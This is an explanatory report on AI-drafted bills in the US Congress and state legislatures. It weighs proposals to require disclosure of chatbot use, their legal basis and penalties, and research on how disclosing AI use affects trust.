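Researchers could at least measure a detector's false-positive rate. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress, which ended almost six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any flag on those bills would be a mistake. A 1% rate would produce about 65 flags, and a 0.1% rate about 7. Decker's collection starts in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it contains almost no bills certain to predate ChatGPT.

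Measuring how many AI-drafted bills a detector misses would be harder, because researchers would need bills whose origin they already knew. They could have Claude write some, but they would also need experienced attorneys to redraft them as the House's drafting office does.

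## Proposals to require disclosure

Detectors and spending records rarely show whether a chatbot drafted a particular bill, so the obvious alternative is to require anyone who used one to disclose it. Nobody in Congress appears to have proposed such a rule for bill text. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no bill, resolution or rules recommendation that would create one, but they did not cover Congress.gov's own search engine or members' testimony on next year's House rules, so a little-noticed proposal could exist.

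### Ideas for the next House rules

The House adopts its rules every two years and will next do so in January 2027. The House Rules Committee held its *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026) on 2 September, 16 days after Politico's story on the drafting office. Members asked for proxy voting for new parents, a shared schedule of committee meetings, and bills with one lead sponsor from each party, according to Roll Call's *Members renew proxy voting push ahead of next Congress* (2026). That article does not mention AI disclosure, although a news story covers only part of a hearing.

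Democrats won the House in November, so they will write its next rules package. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, told Roll Call before the election that he would add proxy voting for new parents to it.

Outside reformers have had other priorities too. Twelve organizations signed The Congressional Reform Project's *An Open Letter to The House of Representatives* on 5 November. They asked for more staff and better pay, more chances for popular bills to get a vote, stronger ethics rules, and a select committee on House reform. The ethics request covers stock trading and prediction markets but not AI. One signatory was the POPVOX Foundation, which is expert on Congress's use of chatbots. For the previous rules package, it made three technology recommendations: a chief data officer, mandatory entry of committee schedules, and electronic cosponsorship.

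The Committee on House Administration's modernization subcommittee could still propose a disclosure requirement. It was collecting ideas for new recommendations in August, according to Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026).

### AI labels for federal agencies

Judging by its title, the closest bill is H.R. 6571, the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in December 2025 with Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican. It would forbid a "Federal official" to publish content that generative AI created or manipulated unless the content carries a plain-language disclaimer briefly explaining how the official made it and with what technology.

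Members of Congress and their staff are not "Federal officials" under the bill. The term covers the president, the vice president, and officers and employees of an agency, and the bill defines "agency" using a section of the U.S. Code that expressly excludes Congress. Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill would force government agencies to label AI content* describes the bill's scope in the same way.

The bill would do little about legislative text from agencies either. If a lawyer at the Department of Education had ChatGPT write a definition that a House committee asked for, and sent it privately, the lawyer would not have to disclose the use of AI, because the bill exempts any communication "not intended for public release". If the department later posted the definition online, a second exemption would probably apply. It covers routine text that an official drafts with AI to save time, as long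 as agency staff review it before publication.

If a disclosure rule for House bills included that second exemption, almost no bill would need a label, because almost every bill passes through an aide or attorney who could say they had reviewed it. Foster and Sessions seem to have been more worried about fake images and video, which are just as misleading after a staff member reviews them.

The bill still has some useful enforcement provisions. An official who broke the rule could face discipline, and the agency would have to retract the content and explain what went wrong. However, the duty to label could take effect before there are guidelines on what a label should look like. The duty would begin 90 days after enactment, but the White House budget office would have 180 days to write the guidelines.

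The Lobby News' *H.R. 6571* lists only one action after the bill's introduction, its referral to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the same day. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January.

Representative Sara Jacobs of California offered a one-sentence amendment to the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require Defense Department officials to disclose whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare any report or briefing they gave Congress and, if so, how.

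Under Foster's bill, an unlabeled document could be human work or AI work from an official who ignored the law. Jacobs's amendment would require officials to state every time whether they used AI, so an official who wanted to hide it would have to lie rather than just omit a label. The amendment doesn't define generative AI, set a minimum amount of use or provide a penalty.

Jacobs's amendment was meant to let Congress know when the Pentagon had used AI on material it sent to Congress. Nobody proposed an equivalent for amendments to the bill. The drafting office's time stamp on Jacobs's amendment is 18 June 2026, six days before a reporter posted the stray Claude line from the summary of Anna Paulina Luna's amendment to the same bill.

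### Naming the members behind amendments

The *Legislative Accountability Act* (H.R. 3507, 2025) would require footnotes in bills naming the member behind each adopted amendment, but it does not address AI. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, back the proposal. Committee chairs would have three legislative days after reporting a bill to submit the names.

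For most amendments, the footnote would tell the public little because it would repeat a name already on the amendment, as it would with Luna's. The bill would matter more for the tax and spending committees, whose chairs would have to name each member responsible for a provision, even one that was never a separate amendment. If a caregivers' tax deduction appeared in a 900-page tax bill, a reporter could see whom to ask about it.

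The reporter would still have to ask where the deduction came from, because the footnote would identify the responsible member, who may have got it from an aide, a charity or Claude. Footnotes would also appear only from the version a committee reports onward, and most bills never get that far. But attaching origin to a particular provision is a good idea for AI disclosure, because "Claude wrote the first version of section 4" is much more useful than a label on the whole bill.

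### Members who disclosed AI use voluntarily

Some lawmakers have disclosed AI use without a rule requiring it. In January 2023, Ted Lieu disclosed that ChatGPT had written his resolution calling on Congress to focus on AI. The same week, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts used ChatGPT for a speech, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023).

Lieu's use of ChatGPT was easy to disclose. His House resolution expressed an opinion and amended no law, so there was no risk of ChatGPT citing the wrong section to amend. Using AI was also the whole point of the resolution, so disclosing it brought publicity. An aide who has Claude write the definitions in a veterans' bill gets no such publicity from disclosing it and may look lazy.

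Other legislators have disclosed using AI on texts with more legal content. Representative Ro Khanna of California said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to draft parts of federal legislation, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Among state legislators, Clyde Vanel of New York disclosed using AI to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, and Alexander Kolodin of Arizona used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes. These cases show that sponsors can disclose AI use without disastrous consequences for themselves, but not how many others used AI without disclosing it.

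### California's proposed constitutional limit

The most drastic proposal comes from Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly. She told NPR that she planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, and Krell does not propose an outright ban on using it for drafting. Her description of the amendment is narrower than NPR's headline, which describes an effort to stop AI from writing the state's laws.

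The amendment would go into Article IV of the California Constitution, which covers the legislature. It needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because she wants voters to discuss what AI should do. She had not introduced it as of NPR's report, so the official wording could differ from her description.

Under Krell's proposal, a law would be invalid if AI were shown to have replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would determine this or how. Law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that legislation against AI use must be precise about what is off limits and for whom.

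As Krell described it, the amendment does not require disclosure and might well discourage it. If California enacted a tax on trucking companies and the sponsor had said publicly that Claude suggested the rate, the companies would have a reason to sue and could quote the sponsor in their lawsuit. A sponsor who kept quiet would be much safer. Anyone who wants lawmakers to be candid about AI should probably avoid a penalty this large, at least when it depends on a test this vague.

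### Other states and the courts

A news search found no state legislature that requires disclosure of AI-drafted bill text. This is weak evidence, because a legislature's rules for its staff may be internal, as the House's are, and news outlets seldom report on such rules. McQue reported in Transformer that no regulations limited the use of AI to write laws or required a human to draft them.

Some judges moved much faster than Congress. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. The comparison with Congress is imperfect because a judge can fine a lawyer who files invented cases and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for them, while a House bill has no opposing lawyer at the drafting stage. But Starr's order tied disclosure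 to a check, which would also work well for House bills, because an attorney in the drafting office needs to know whether anyone has looked up the citations.

### Who would have to disclose

The sponsoring member is the simplest person to hold responsible, because every bill has exactly one sponsor, whose name is public, and the House has authority over its members. But the sponsor may know less about the draft than anyone else involved. If a charity's advocate had Claude write a caregivers' bill and emailed it without saying so, the sponsor could truthfully report no knowledge of any AI use.

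If the duty to disclose fell on the aide who handles the text, it would fall on someone more likely to know how the text was written. But the aide may not know either, so a workable rule would also need to require the aide to ask. Before sending outside text to the drafting office, the aide would email the charity's advocate to ask whether a chatbot wrote the first version of any of it, then pass on the answer or report that there was no reply. This would take perhaps a minute per draft. It would fail if the advocate lied, or had received the text from a coalition partner and didn't know.

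Drafting attorneys are a poor choice to enforce a disclosure rule. They can suspect AI use but usually can't confirm it, and confidentiality stops them from reporting a client to anyone outside the office.

### How much AI use should count

A rule also needs a threshold, and the existing proposals point in different directions. Jacobs's amendment would count any use. Krell's would count use that replaces human judgment. A third possibility is to count text whose first version came mainly from a chatbot. The results differ even for one simple tax bill:

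| What happened | Any use | AI wrote the first version | AI replaced human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aide asks Claude how three states define "caregiver", then writes the bill | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| An aide writes the bill and has Claude tidy the sentences | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| An aide decides on a refundable credit and has Claude write the text | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
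| Claude recommends a deduction, and the aide writes it up without considering alternatives | Counts | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
| An aide asks for "tax relief for caregivers" and sends in the answer unread | Counts | Counts | Counts |

A rule requiring disclosure of any AI use would be easy to apply but would soon cover nearly every bill. Microsoft sells Copilot as part of its office software, and an aide who accepted one suggested sentence would have to disclose it. If 95% of bills carried the label, an attorney couldn't use it to decide which drafts need extra care.

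The judgment test covers what matters most, but the answers would be unreliable. Few aides will admit in writing that they let a chatbot make their decisions. An aide who glanced at the deduction and thought it looked fine may sincerely believe that a person made the choice.

An aide can honestly answer in a few seconds whether a chatbot wrote the first version of a bill. But asking only that would miss cases where Claude recommends a deduction and the aide types it up, which the drafting office would want to know about. A form could also ask, "Which policy choices in this draft has the member's office not yet settled?" That question would be worth asking about human drafts as well.

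It also matters whether a disclosure rule applies to whole bills or to individual sections. A long bill might contain one section from Claude and thirty from committee lawyers. If the rule required disclosure only for bills drafted "mainly" by AI, this bill would be exempt, and the attorney would get no warning about the section Claude drafted.

### A public line with each bill

A statement of constitutional authority accompanies every House bill and appears in the Congressional Record. Adding a line to that statement, such as "Generative AI produced the first version of sections 2 and 3", would need no new form or publication.

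Statements in the Congressional Record have carried an extra line before. In 2024, they also gave the "single subject" of each bill. The single subject of Anthony D'Esposito's H.R. 9601, for instance, was stopping outside companies from selling unauthorized restaurant reservations. Several statements from May 2025 have no such line, so the House can evidently add a line for one Congress and drop it in the next.

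Those May 2025 statements also suggest that AI disclosures could become boilerplate. Yassamin Ansari, Don Beyer and Shontel Brown introduced three consecutive bills, and all three statements cite Article I, Section 8 without specifying a clause. That section lists most of Congress's powers, from taxing to declaring war, so a reader learns almost nothing about the particular bill from the citation. Offices might similarly attach "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this bill" to every bill, which would satisfy a loosely worded rule without giving readers useful information. A question that permits only "yes, in these sections", "no" or "unknown" would be harder to answer with boilerplate.

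The bigger defect is that the requirement covers only bills and joint resolutions, which can become law. Simple resolutions need no statement, so Lieu's, the one text everyone agrees ChatGPT wrote, would have been exempt. Amendments need no statement either, which would exclude Luna's amendment and the one-line spending amendments that a Republican aide said he writes with Copilot.

A disclosure line attached to each bill at introduction would have covered only about a fifth of the bills and amendments that the House drafting office's attorneys worked on in the 118th Congress, even if the office had prepared every bill that members introduced.

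A disclosure line in an introduced bill would come too late to help the attorneys who work on the draft. By then, an attorney may already have spent days finding out that nobody chose a particular provision, such as a deduction. The line could also go out of date, because committees often replace a bill's text. A statement about section 2 of the introduced version may not apply to section 2 of the version that passes.

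### A private note to the drafting office

A note to the drafting office would disclose the use of AI when that information is most useful. An aide requesting a bill might write: "A charity sent us this. They used Claude for all of it. The member wants a credit but hasn't decided whether it should be refundable. Nobody has checked the citations." The attorney would know to settle whether the credit is refundable first and to check every section number, and could reasonably ignore most of the polished wording.

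A disclosure note would work for amendments and for bills that are never introduced. It would also help on the "formatting only" track, where an attorney does no legal review. If an aide on that track reported using AI, the office could ask whether the aide was sure about skipping legal review.

An aide has less to fear from a private note, because the office has to keep it confidential. Aides should therefore be more honest in a note than in the Congressional Record, though admitting to the attorney that a chatbot did the work would still be embarrassing. A routine question on the request form would make this easier, because people are more comfortable ticking a box that everyone must tick than volunteering the information.

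The drawback is that the public learns nothing about any particular bill. The office could still publish totals without identifying clients. It already reports to appropriators how many requests it receives, and it could add how many came with AI-drafted text. If aides answered "yes" for 4,000 of 20,000 requests, Congress and the public would have an estimate of a number that nobody has measured. The estimate would be a minimum, because some aides would not know or would not say.

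If the two were combined, the aide would answer the question privately at the start, and the sponsor would publish the answer at introduction. An aide who knows that "yes" will become a public label has a reason to answer "no" to the attorney, who then loses the warning. The private note seems clearly better if the main aim is to prevent mistakes, and it would be sensible to try it alone first. But only the public line would let voters know how members produce legislation, and if that is the aim, the loss of candor may be worth it.

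### Penalties

A missing disclosure is easy to penalize. House rules don't allow a member to introduce a bill without a statement of constitutional authority, and the House could treat a missing AI disclosure the same way. The drafting office could send back a request form if the AI question is blank, although refusing to help a member at all might conflict with its legal duty to serve every member.

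False answers would be much harder to prove. An AI detector's result would be a weak basis for punishing anyone. Proof would more likely come from a former aide, a saved chatbot conversation, or a stray line like the one in Luna's summary, all of which are rare.

The House could discipline a member who lied, and an office could dismiss an aide who did. For an honest mistake, a corrected statement in the Congressional Record would be enough. Foster's remedy of retracting the content makes sense for an agency's video, but a sponsor can't take back or rewrite a bill once the House has referred it to committee.

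A House rule could not strike down the resulting law, which is the remedy Krell proposes. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court refused to check whether Congress had passed the exact text of a bill that the presiding officers of both chambers had signed. A court that won't check a signed bill against the chambers' journals is very unlikely to strike down a law because a sponsor filled in an AI statement incorrectly.

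Courts would also have trouble punishing a member for not disclosing AI use. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned outside Congress about legislative acts, which include introducing a bill, and the Supreme Court has extended much of that protection to aides. Enforcement would mostly fall to the House, whose members may be reluctant to question one another about using chatbots.

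### The House's power over its own rules

Article I, Section 5 of the Constitution lets each chamber "determine the Rules of its Proceedings", so the House could adopt a disclosure rule for members and staff by majority vote, without the Senate or the president. In *H. Res. 5* (2025), the House followed its usual method of adopting the previous Congress's rules with amendments and adding separate orders. A disclosure requirement could be one of those orders, which would make it a two-year trial.

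The House's power to set its own rules is limited by *United States v. Ballin* (1892), in which the Supreme Court held that a chamber's rules may not ignore constitutional restraints or violate fundamental rights, and that a rule's method must be reasonably related to its intended result. A required question about how a member's office prepared a bill should easily meet this standard. Members already have to state the constitutional basis for their bills, and catching errors before introduction is at least as practical a purpose.

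Passing a statute instead would gain little. Burchett's bill would put the amendment footnotes into law, but it states that either chamber may change the requirement for itself at any time, like any other rule. A law about the House's internal procedure needs the agreement of both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto, yet a later House can undo its effect by a simple majority.

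As a smaller step, the Committee on House Administration could amend HITPOL 8 to require disclosure by staff. The drafting office could probably add a question to its request form on its own initiative, because its attorneys already ask clients about the history and purpose of a draft. If the question were optional, there would be no penalty for leaving it blank, but the office could start asking it immediately.

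### Binding lobbyists

A general requirement that lobbyists disclose their use of generative AI in drafting bills would need an act of Congress, most likely an amendment to the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Such a law would raise First Amendment questions, because sending a proposed bill to a representative is both speech and petitioning the government, and the law would compel the sender to include a disclosure.

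The Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory disclosure by lobbyists. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld an earlier lobbying law, after reading it narrowly, because Congress had a strong interest in knowing who was paying people to influence it and how much. A federal appeals court upheld an expansion of the current lobbying act in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009). But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists because the state had not tailored the demand closely enough to its purpose.

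A question about AI use differs from the questions in these cases. Knowing that Citigroup paid for a draft helps a member judge whose interests it serves, while knowing that Citigroup's lawyers used Claude helps with the narrower problem of whether the draft is likely to contain certain kinds of mistakes. A court might consider this a weaker interest in disclosure. But the burden on the speaker is also lighter, because the answer is a plain fact about a document and exposes no donors to harassment. The outcome would probably depend on how narrowly Congress wrote the law.

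A defensible disclosure requirement might apply only to registered lobbyists, only to proposed legislative text, and only when an official asks. The Lobbying Disclosure Act already requires lobbyists to identify their client in a conversation if an official asks. A requirement covering every citizen who emails a bill idea to Congress would be much harder to justify. A retired nurse who used ChatGPT to put a complaint into legal language would risk breaking federal law by leaving out a disclaimer.

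The House could avoid most First Amendment problems with a disclosure rule by regulating what its own staff do with drafts. An office could ask every outside group about AI use and decline to forward a draft if the group didn't answer. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't oblige policymakers to listen to anyone in particular. A group could still send whatever it liked, and any member could still read it. The practice would be harder to defend legally if an office asked only the groups it disagreed with.

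## Reactions and the case for and against disclosure

Few people responded publicly to Politico's story, and those who did said little about disclosure. Web and news searches, though not exhaustive, found no comments from House members or officers after it was published on 17 August. The House is normally in recess in August, and most members were campaigning for the November elections, which may partly explain the silence.

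### Responses to the Politico story

Other outlets quoted two lawmakers, Joe Morelle of New York and Norma Torres of California, who had given Politico their statements before publication. Both are Democrats on the Committee on House Administration. Morelle said that AI "cannot replace the skilled and dedicated professionals" in the drafting office, according to The Next Web. He also warned that relying on AI could produce language that doesn't match a member's intent, according to *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (Charles, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. Torres said that members and their staff are responsible for the bills they introduce. Neither statement, as quoted, called for disclosure. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the committee's Democrats will soon be able to change its AI policy.

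The Washington Post published an investigation on 13 August, four days before Politico's story. In it, Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, said, "We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us." Senator Elissa Slotkin told the Post that she had written her office's AI policy partly to keep "absolute schlock" out of her memos, as The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported. Luna had defended her staff's AI use in June.

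The reactions came from commentators. On the day of publication, Townhall and the progressive site Raw Story ran similar articles that relied on Politico's sources and focused mainly on errors. Charles added that both parties use AI to write legislation. Gizmodo compared AI-drafted bills to AI-written lawsuits, saying that in both cases AI gives more people the confidence to produce technical documents and makes more work for those who have to read them. The Next Web recalled that someone had filed 55 reports of software vulnerabilities within days, 54 of which AI had invented.

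The most substantial response, on TaxProf Blog, blamed Congress's loss of expertise. TaxProf Blog, Raw Story and Gizmodo did not propose that anyone disclose AI use. The Next Web described disclosure as patchy but suggested no rule. Most arguments about disclosure therefore come from people discussing AI in lawmaking more generally.

### The public's interest in knowing

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, has come close to arguing that the public should know when AI writes a proposed law. Before the Politico story, she told McQue that AI was starting to create laws although nobody had agreed that it should, and that the general public could not question how and why lawmakers used it. She doesn't call for a disclosure rule in her published remarks, but people can't question a use of AI they don't know about.

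The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new government office would use AI to suggest changes to the law and speed up legislation by as much as 70%, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025). The plan astonished many people, but the government had at least disclosed it. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* pointed out that a legislature can also start using AI without an announcement or rule change, because it takes only one legislator or assistant.

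Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and John Curtis introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require clear labels on AI-generated digital content, according to *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This does not show that they support labels on AI-drafted bills, since their concern was what people see online.

One argument against disclosure is that the text of a bill is already public, so a reader can judge whether caregivers should get a deduction without knowing who or what wrote the section. In practice, few people read bills closely enough to notice that a definition of "State" on page 40 leaves out tribal nations. If the public knew that a chatbot had written the definitions, a reporter or a tribal organization would know to check them first.

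Labeling the AI-drafted sections of a bill helps reporters find errors only if chatbots make more mistakes than people do. If chatbots come to make fewer, reporters who relied on the labels would check the wrong sections, so this argument for public disclosure may be temporary. However good chatbots become, a voter may still want to know whether the member's office made the choices in a bill.

Al Novstrup, a Republican in the South Dakota House, compared generative AI to the internet searches, books and newspaper articles that lawmakers have long relied on (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*). Nobody expects a sponsor to disclose a web search. The comparison works well for AI-assisted text, such as a bill whose author asked Claude how three states define "caregiver", but badly for AI-drafted text, because a newspaper article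 doesn't give an aide a finished section in which the choice between a tax credit and a deduction has already been made.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman who proposed it, revealed this afterward and said the council would not have voted on it if he had told them first. If he was right, his colleagues lacked a fact that would have changed their decision. But disclosure would not have changed the ordinance's text, and it might have blocked a measure they were all willing to support on its merits.

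### The member's responsibility

Torres told Politico that responsibility for legislation "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". On this view, members answer for every bill they introduce, whoever drafted it. Aides have ghostwritten members' speeches for almost as long as Congress has existed, and lobbyists supply bills that members adopt with few changes. Law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. If voters are never told that an intern drafted part of a bill, it is hard to see why they must be told when Claude did.

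Torres's position arguably requires some disclosure, and she didn't say it was unnecessary. A member can meaningfully take responsibility for a bill only by having someone check it, and the right checks depend on how the staff produced it. If an aide pastes in Claude's answer without telling anyone, the member is answerable for a risk that only the aide knows about. The argument from responsibility is therefore a good reason to oppose public labels but a poor reason for staff not to tell a supervisor.

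The Post noted that the ghostwriting comparison is limited because a member can summon or fire a speechwriter but not a chatbot. Firth-Butterfield made a similar point when she told McQue that nobody can hold AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words. A chatbot will offer an explanation if an aide asks, but the explanation may be a plausible reason composed afterward. This is a good reason to make a person answer for the text, which is what Torres wants.

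Political responsibility is a fairly strong check on unpopular policies, but members rarely face consequences for drafting mistakes such as bad definitions. Attorneys correct many of these mistakes before introduction, most bills never get a vote, and few voters would punish a member for a wrong subsection number.

Some aides have chosen not to use AI to write in their member's name. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, asks Claude for reporters' contact details but won't use it to write anything in Fields's name, which she called "a bit of a gray area". Her college professors ran students' work through AI detectors, but Congress has no such checks, so she applies the rule to herself.

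### Too few experts

TaxProf Blog argues that Congress has lost drafting expertise, relying partly on George Yin's research on "structural" tax legislation, meaning bills that repair the basic workings of the tax system. Yin attributed the decline of such bills partly to a growing share of partisan staff after 1990. He also found that the nonpartisan Joint Committee on Taxation had shifted its focus toward estimating revenue and away from helping to write legislation. These changes left fewer people to tell an aide that a deduction was the wrong choice. The blog also raises the concern that chatbots will make this worse, because experts who spend their days checking AI text for errors have less time to improve policy.

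Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, makes a related argument for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress set up the office in 1974 for independent advice on new technology, and House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Moran notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 357 lobbyists for 535 voting members, more than four times the 78 attorneys in the House drafting office. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the imbalance, since the two groups do different jobs and the lobbyists also cover the Senate.

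Moran was writing about how Congress informs itself, not how it drafts bills. A new technology office could help an aide define "artificial intelligence" in a bill, but it would have no special knowledge of whether a caregivers' credit should be refundable. TaxProf Blog's version of the argument applies much better to drafting.

More experts would probably improve bills more than any disclosure label would. But expertise takes years to rebuild, and attorneys' average experience in the drafting office has fallen even as the office has grown. Adding a question about AI to the office's request form would take almost no effort by comparison.

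Calo told NPR that AI could itself erode expertise, because lawmakers who depend on it may never learn to write laws. Disclosure wouldn't prevent that, since an aide could report using Claude on every bill for years without learning how a deduction works.

### Better tools and training

Five months before the Politico story, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation asked House appropriators for $1 million to create a House office that would train members and aides to use approved AI tools. The office would start with a staff of six. Wilson also requested $650,000, including $50,000 for the House drafting office, so that eight support agencies could test AI products. Each agency would compare at least two products, and the people who do its main work would lead the tests instead of its technical staff.

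Wilson also criticized the standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", which she said no AI system could meet. Her example was the Congressional Research Service, whose leaders wanted a $5.4 million AI platform but said they couldn't accept a single invented citation. Wilson's point is reasonable for research, where a reader can check a summary against the original. But a wrong citation in an enacted bill is law until Congress amends it, so drafting needs a stricter standard, even though human drafters aren't 100 percent accurate either.

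Several people who spoke to Politico doubted that better tools would be enough. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a nonprofit that works to modernize government technology, said AI wasn't capable of drafting legislation "that you would want to enact into law". Ballou, the former head of the drafting office, said it could help lawmakers process information but couldn't replace the art of drafting. Both know the work well, but AI is improving quickly, and their judgments about what it can't do may soon be out of date.

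Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that researchers could have trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft legislation, then compare the results. The drafting office could adapt his idea to test drafting by giving attorneys and chatbots the same policy and having other attorneys grade the bills without knowing who wrote them.

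An aide can already use AI in the gradual way hoped for on TaxProf Blog, by having a chatbot ask questions before it drafts anything, such as whether a caregiver who owes no tax should get the money and whether the benefit ends above a certain income. An aide who brings the answers to the drafting office gives the attorneys much of what they need, whether or not anyone keeps the chatbot's text.

Wilson's proposals would not train the lobbyists and advocacy groups that send Congress text. Better tools would also make AI-drafted text harder to recognize, since an obviously false citation is one of the few clues an attorney has. Attorneys would then depend more on disclosure, although disclosure would matter less because the text would have fewer errors. Training could help with disclosure too, since a session on using Copilot could teach aides what to tell the drafting office.

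### When the supplier has a stake in the bill

The Post's other objection to the ghostwriting comparison was that Congress regulates the technology companies that make chatbots. Ted Lieu and Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, for example, have a bill to create an emergency kill switch for AI systems. If an aide asked ChatGPT to define which systems such a bill should cover, the definition would come from a product of OpenAI, one of the companies it might bind. A threshold set slightly too high could exempt OpenAI's systems. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote Lieu's bill this way.

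Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, told McQue that AI companies could shape a chatbot's output to favor their policy interests, which she called a serious concern. She had asked a chatbot about the harms AI might do to children, businesses and society, and was surprised when it supplied evidence that AI was risky. Her test is mildly reassuring, but the general harms of AI are an easy subject to be candid about. A slant would do more damage in a definition, an exemption or an effective date, where few people would notice it.

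None of these critics cited a case in which a chatbot skewed a bill in its maker's favor. A slant could also arise unintentionally. Calo pointed out that language models learn from existing laws, so they may steer drafters toward past practice. For a new technology, past practice often means little regulation.

When Citigroup's lobbyists gave the House a banking bill, anyone who knew the source could allow for the bank's interests when reading it. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a client's name, and its maker hasn't asked for any particular provision. Nearly nine-tenths of the House spending on AI tools that CNBC counted went to ChatGPT, so a small but consistent slant in that one product could reach many offices, even if each reviewed its own bills carefully.

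When an aide uses generative AI to draft a bill regulating AI companies, disclosure would help with the conflict of interest only if it named the product. "Generative AI assisted with this bill" doesn't identify which company to be wary of. If the aide reported using ChatGPT for the definitions, committee staff could give the same request to Claude and Gemini and compare the answers. That would expose a slant specific to OpenAI's product, but not one that all the companies share, such as a preference for limited liability. A disclosure rule that applied only to bills regulating AI companies would be much narrower than a general one and would address the conflict directly.

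### Labels that people ignore or misread

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California supports telling people when they are dealing with AI. But while promoting a bill on how companies should disclose AI in their products, she warned against "one-size-fits-all labels that individuals ignore or misunderstand", as Capitol Releases quoted her. Both worries apply equally to disclosing the use of AI in bills before Congress.

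The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, has advised communicating clearly when AI outputs are "probabilistic rather than factual". *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) criticizes this advice. All output from generative AI is probabilistic, so a parliament that followed the advice would attach the same warning every time, and people learn to ignore a warning that appears on everything.

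A vague label can do harm if people misunderstand it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research that found readers were averse to news headlines labeled as AI-generated. The researchers attributed this to readers' assumption that AI had produced the whole article without human supervision. A voter could draw the same conclusion about a caregivers' bill even if Claude had only tidied its sentences. Voters might also assume that every unlabeled bill was written entirely by humans, which would be a mistake if many sponsors didn't know AI had been used or didn't disclose it.

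A poorly written disclosure rule can label the wrong texts. According to The Next Web, the European Union's AI Act requires a label on an email that AI has proofread but not on an article that AI wrote. Under a similar House rule, a bill that Claude wrote could go unlabeled while one that an aide wrote and Claude corrected had to carry a label.

More detailed disclosure might solve part of the problem. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that focus groups have asked for fuller disclosure of substantive uses of AI than a bare label provides. A line stating whether anyone had checked a bill's AI-drafted sections would also let careful offices distinguish themselves from careless ones.

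### Experiments on admitting AI use

An aide's reluctance to admit using AI seems well founded. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included communications, analytics and art, and the people being judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

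Schilke and Reimann's basic method was to show participants the same work with and without a statement that AI had contributed to it. Investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when they learned that AI had helped create its advertisement, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Since the work was unchanged, its quality can't explain the difference. Schilke and Reimann traced the loss to legitimacy, meaning whether people saw using AI as a proper way to do the job.

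The researchers then looked for conditions that would remove the loss of trust. Changing the wording of the disclosure didn't prevent it, nor did telling participants about the AI use beforehand. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no decisive difference. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers also reported signs that trust falls even further when someone doesn't disclose their AI use and others find out.

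Other studies have mostly found similar results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes work by Rae in which labeling a writer as an AI user didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of the text, but made them see the writer as less qualified and as having made less effort. This is consistent with an aide's fear that disclosure would make them look lazy. In advertising studies, disclosure helped in some conditions and hurt in others.

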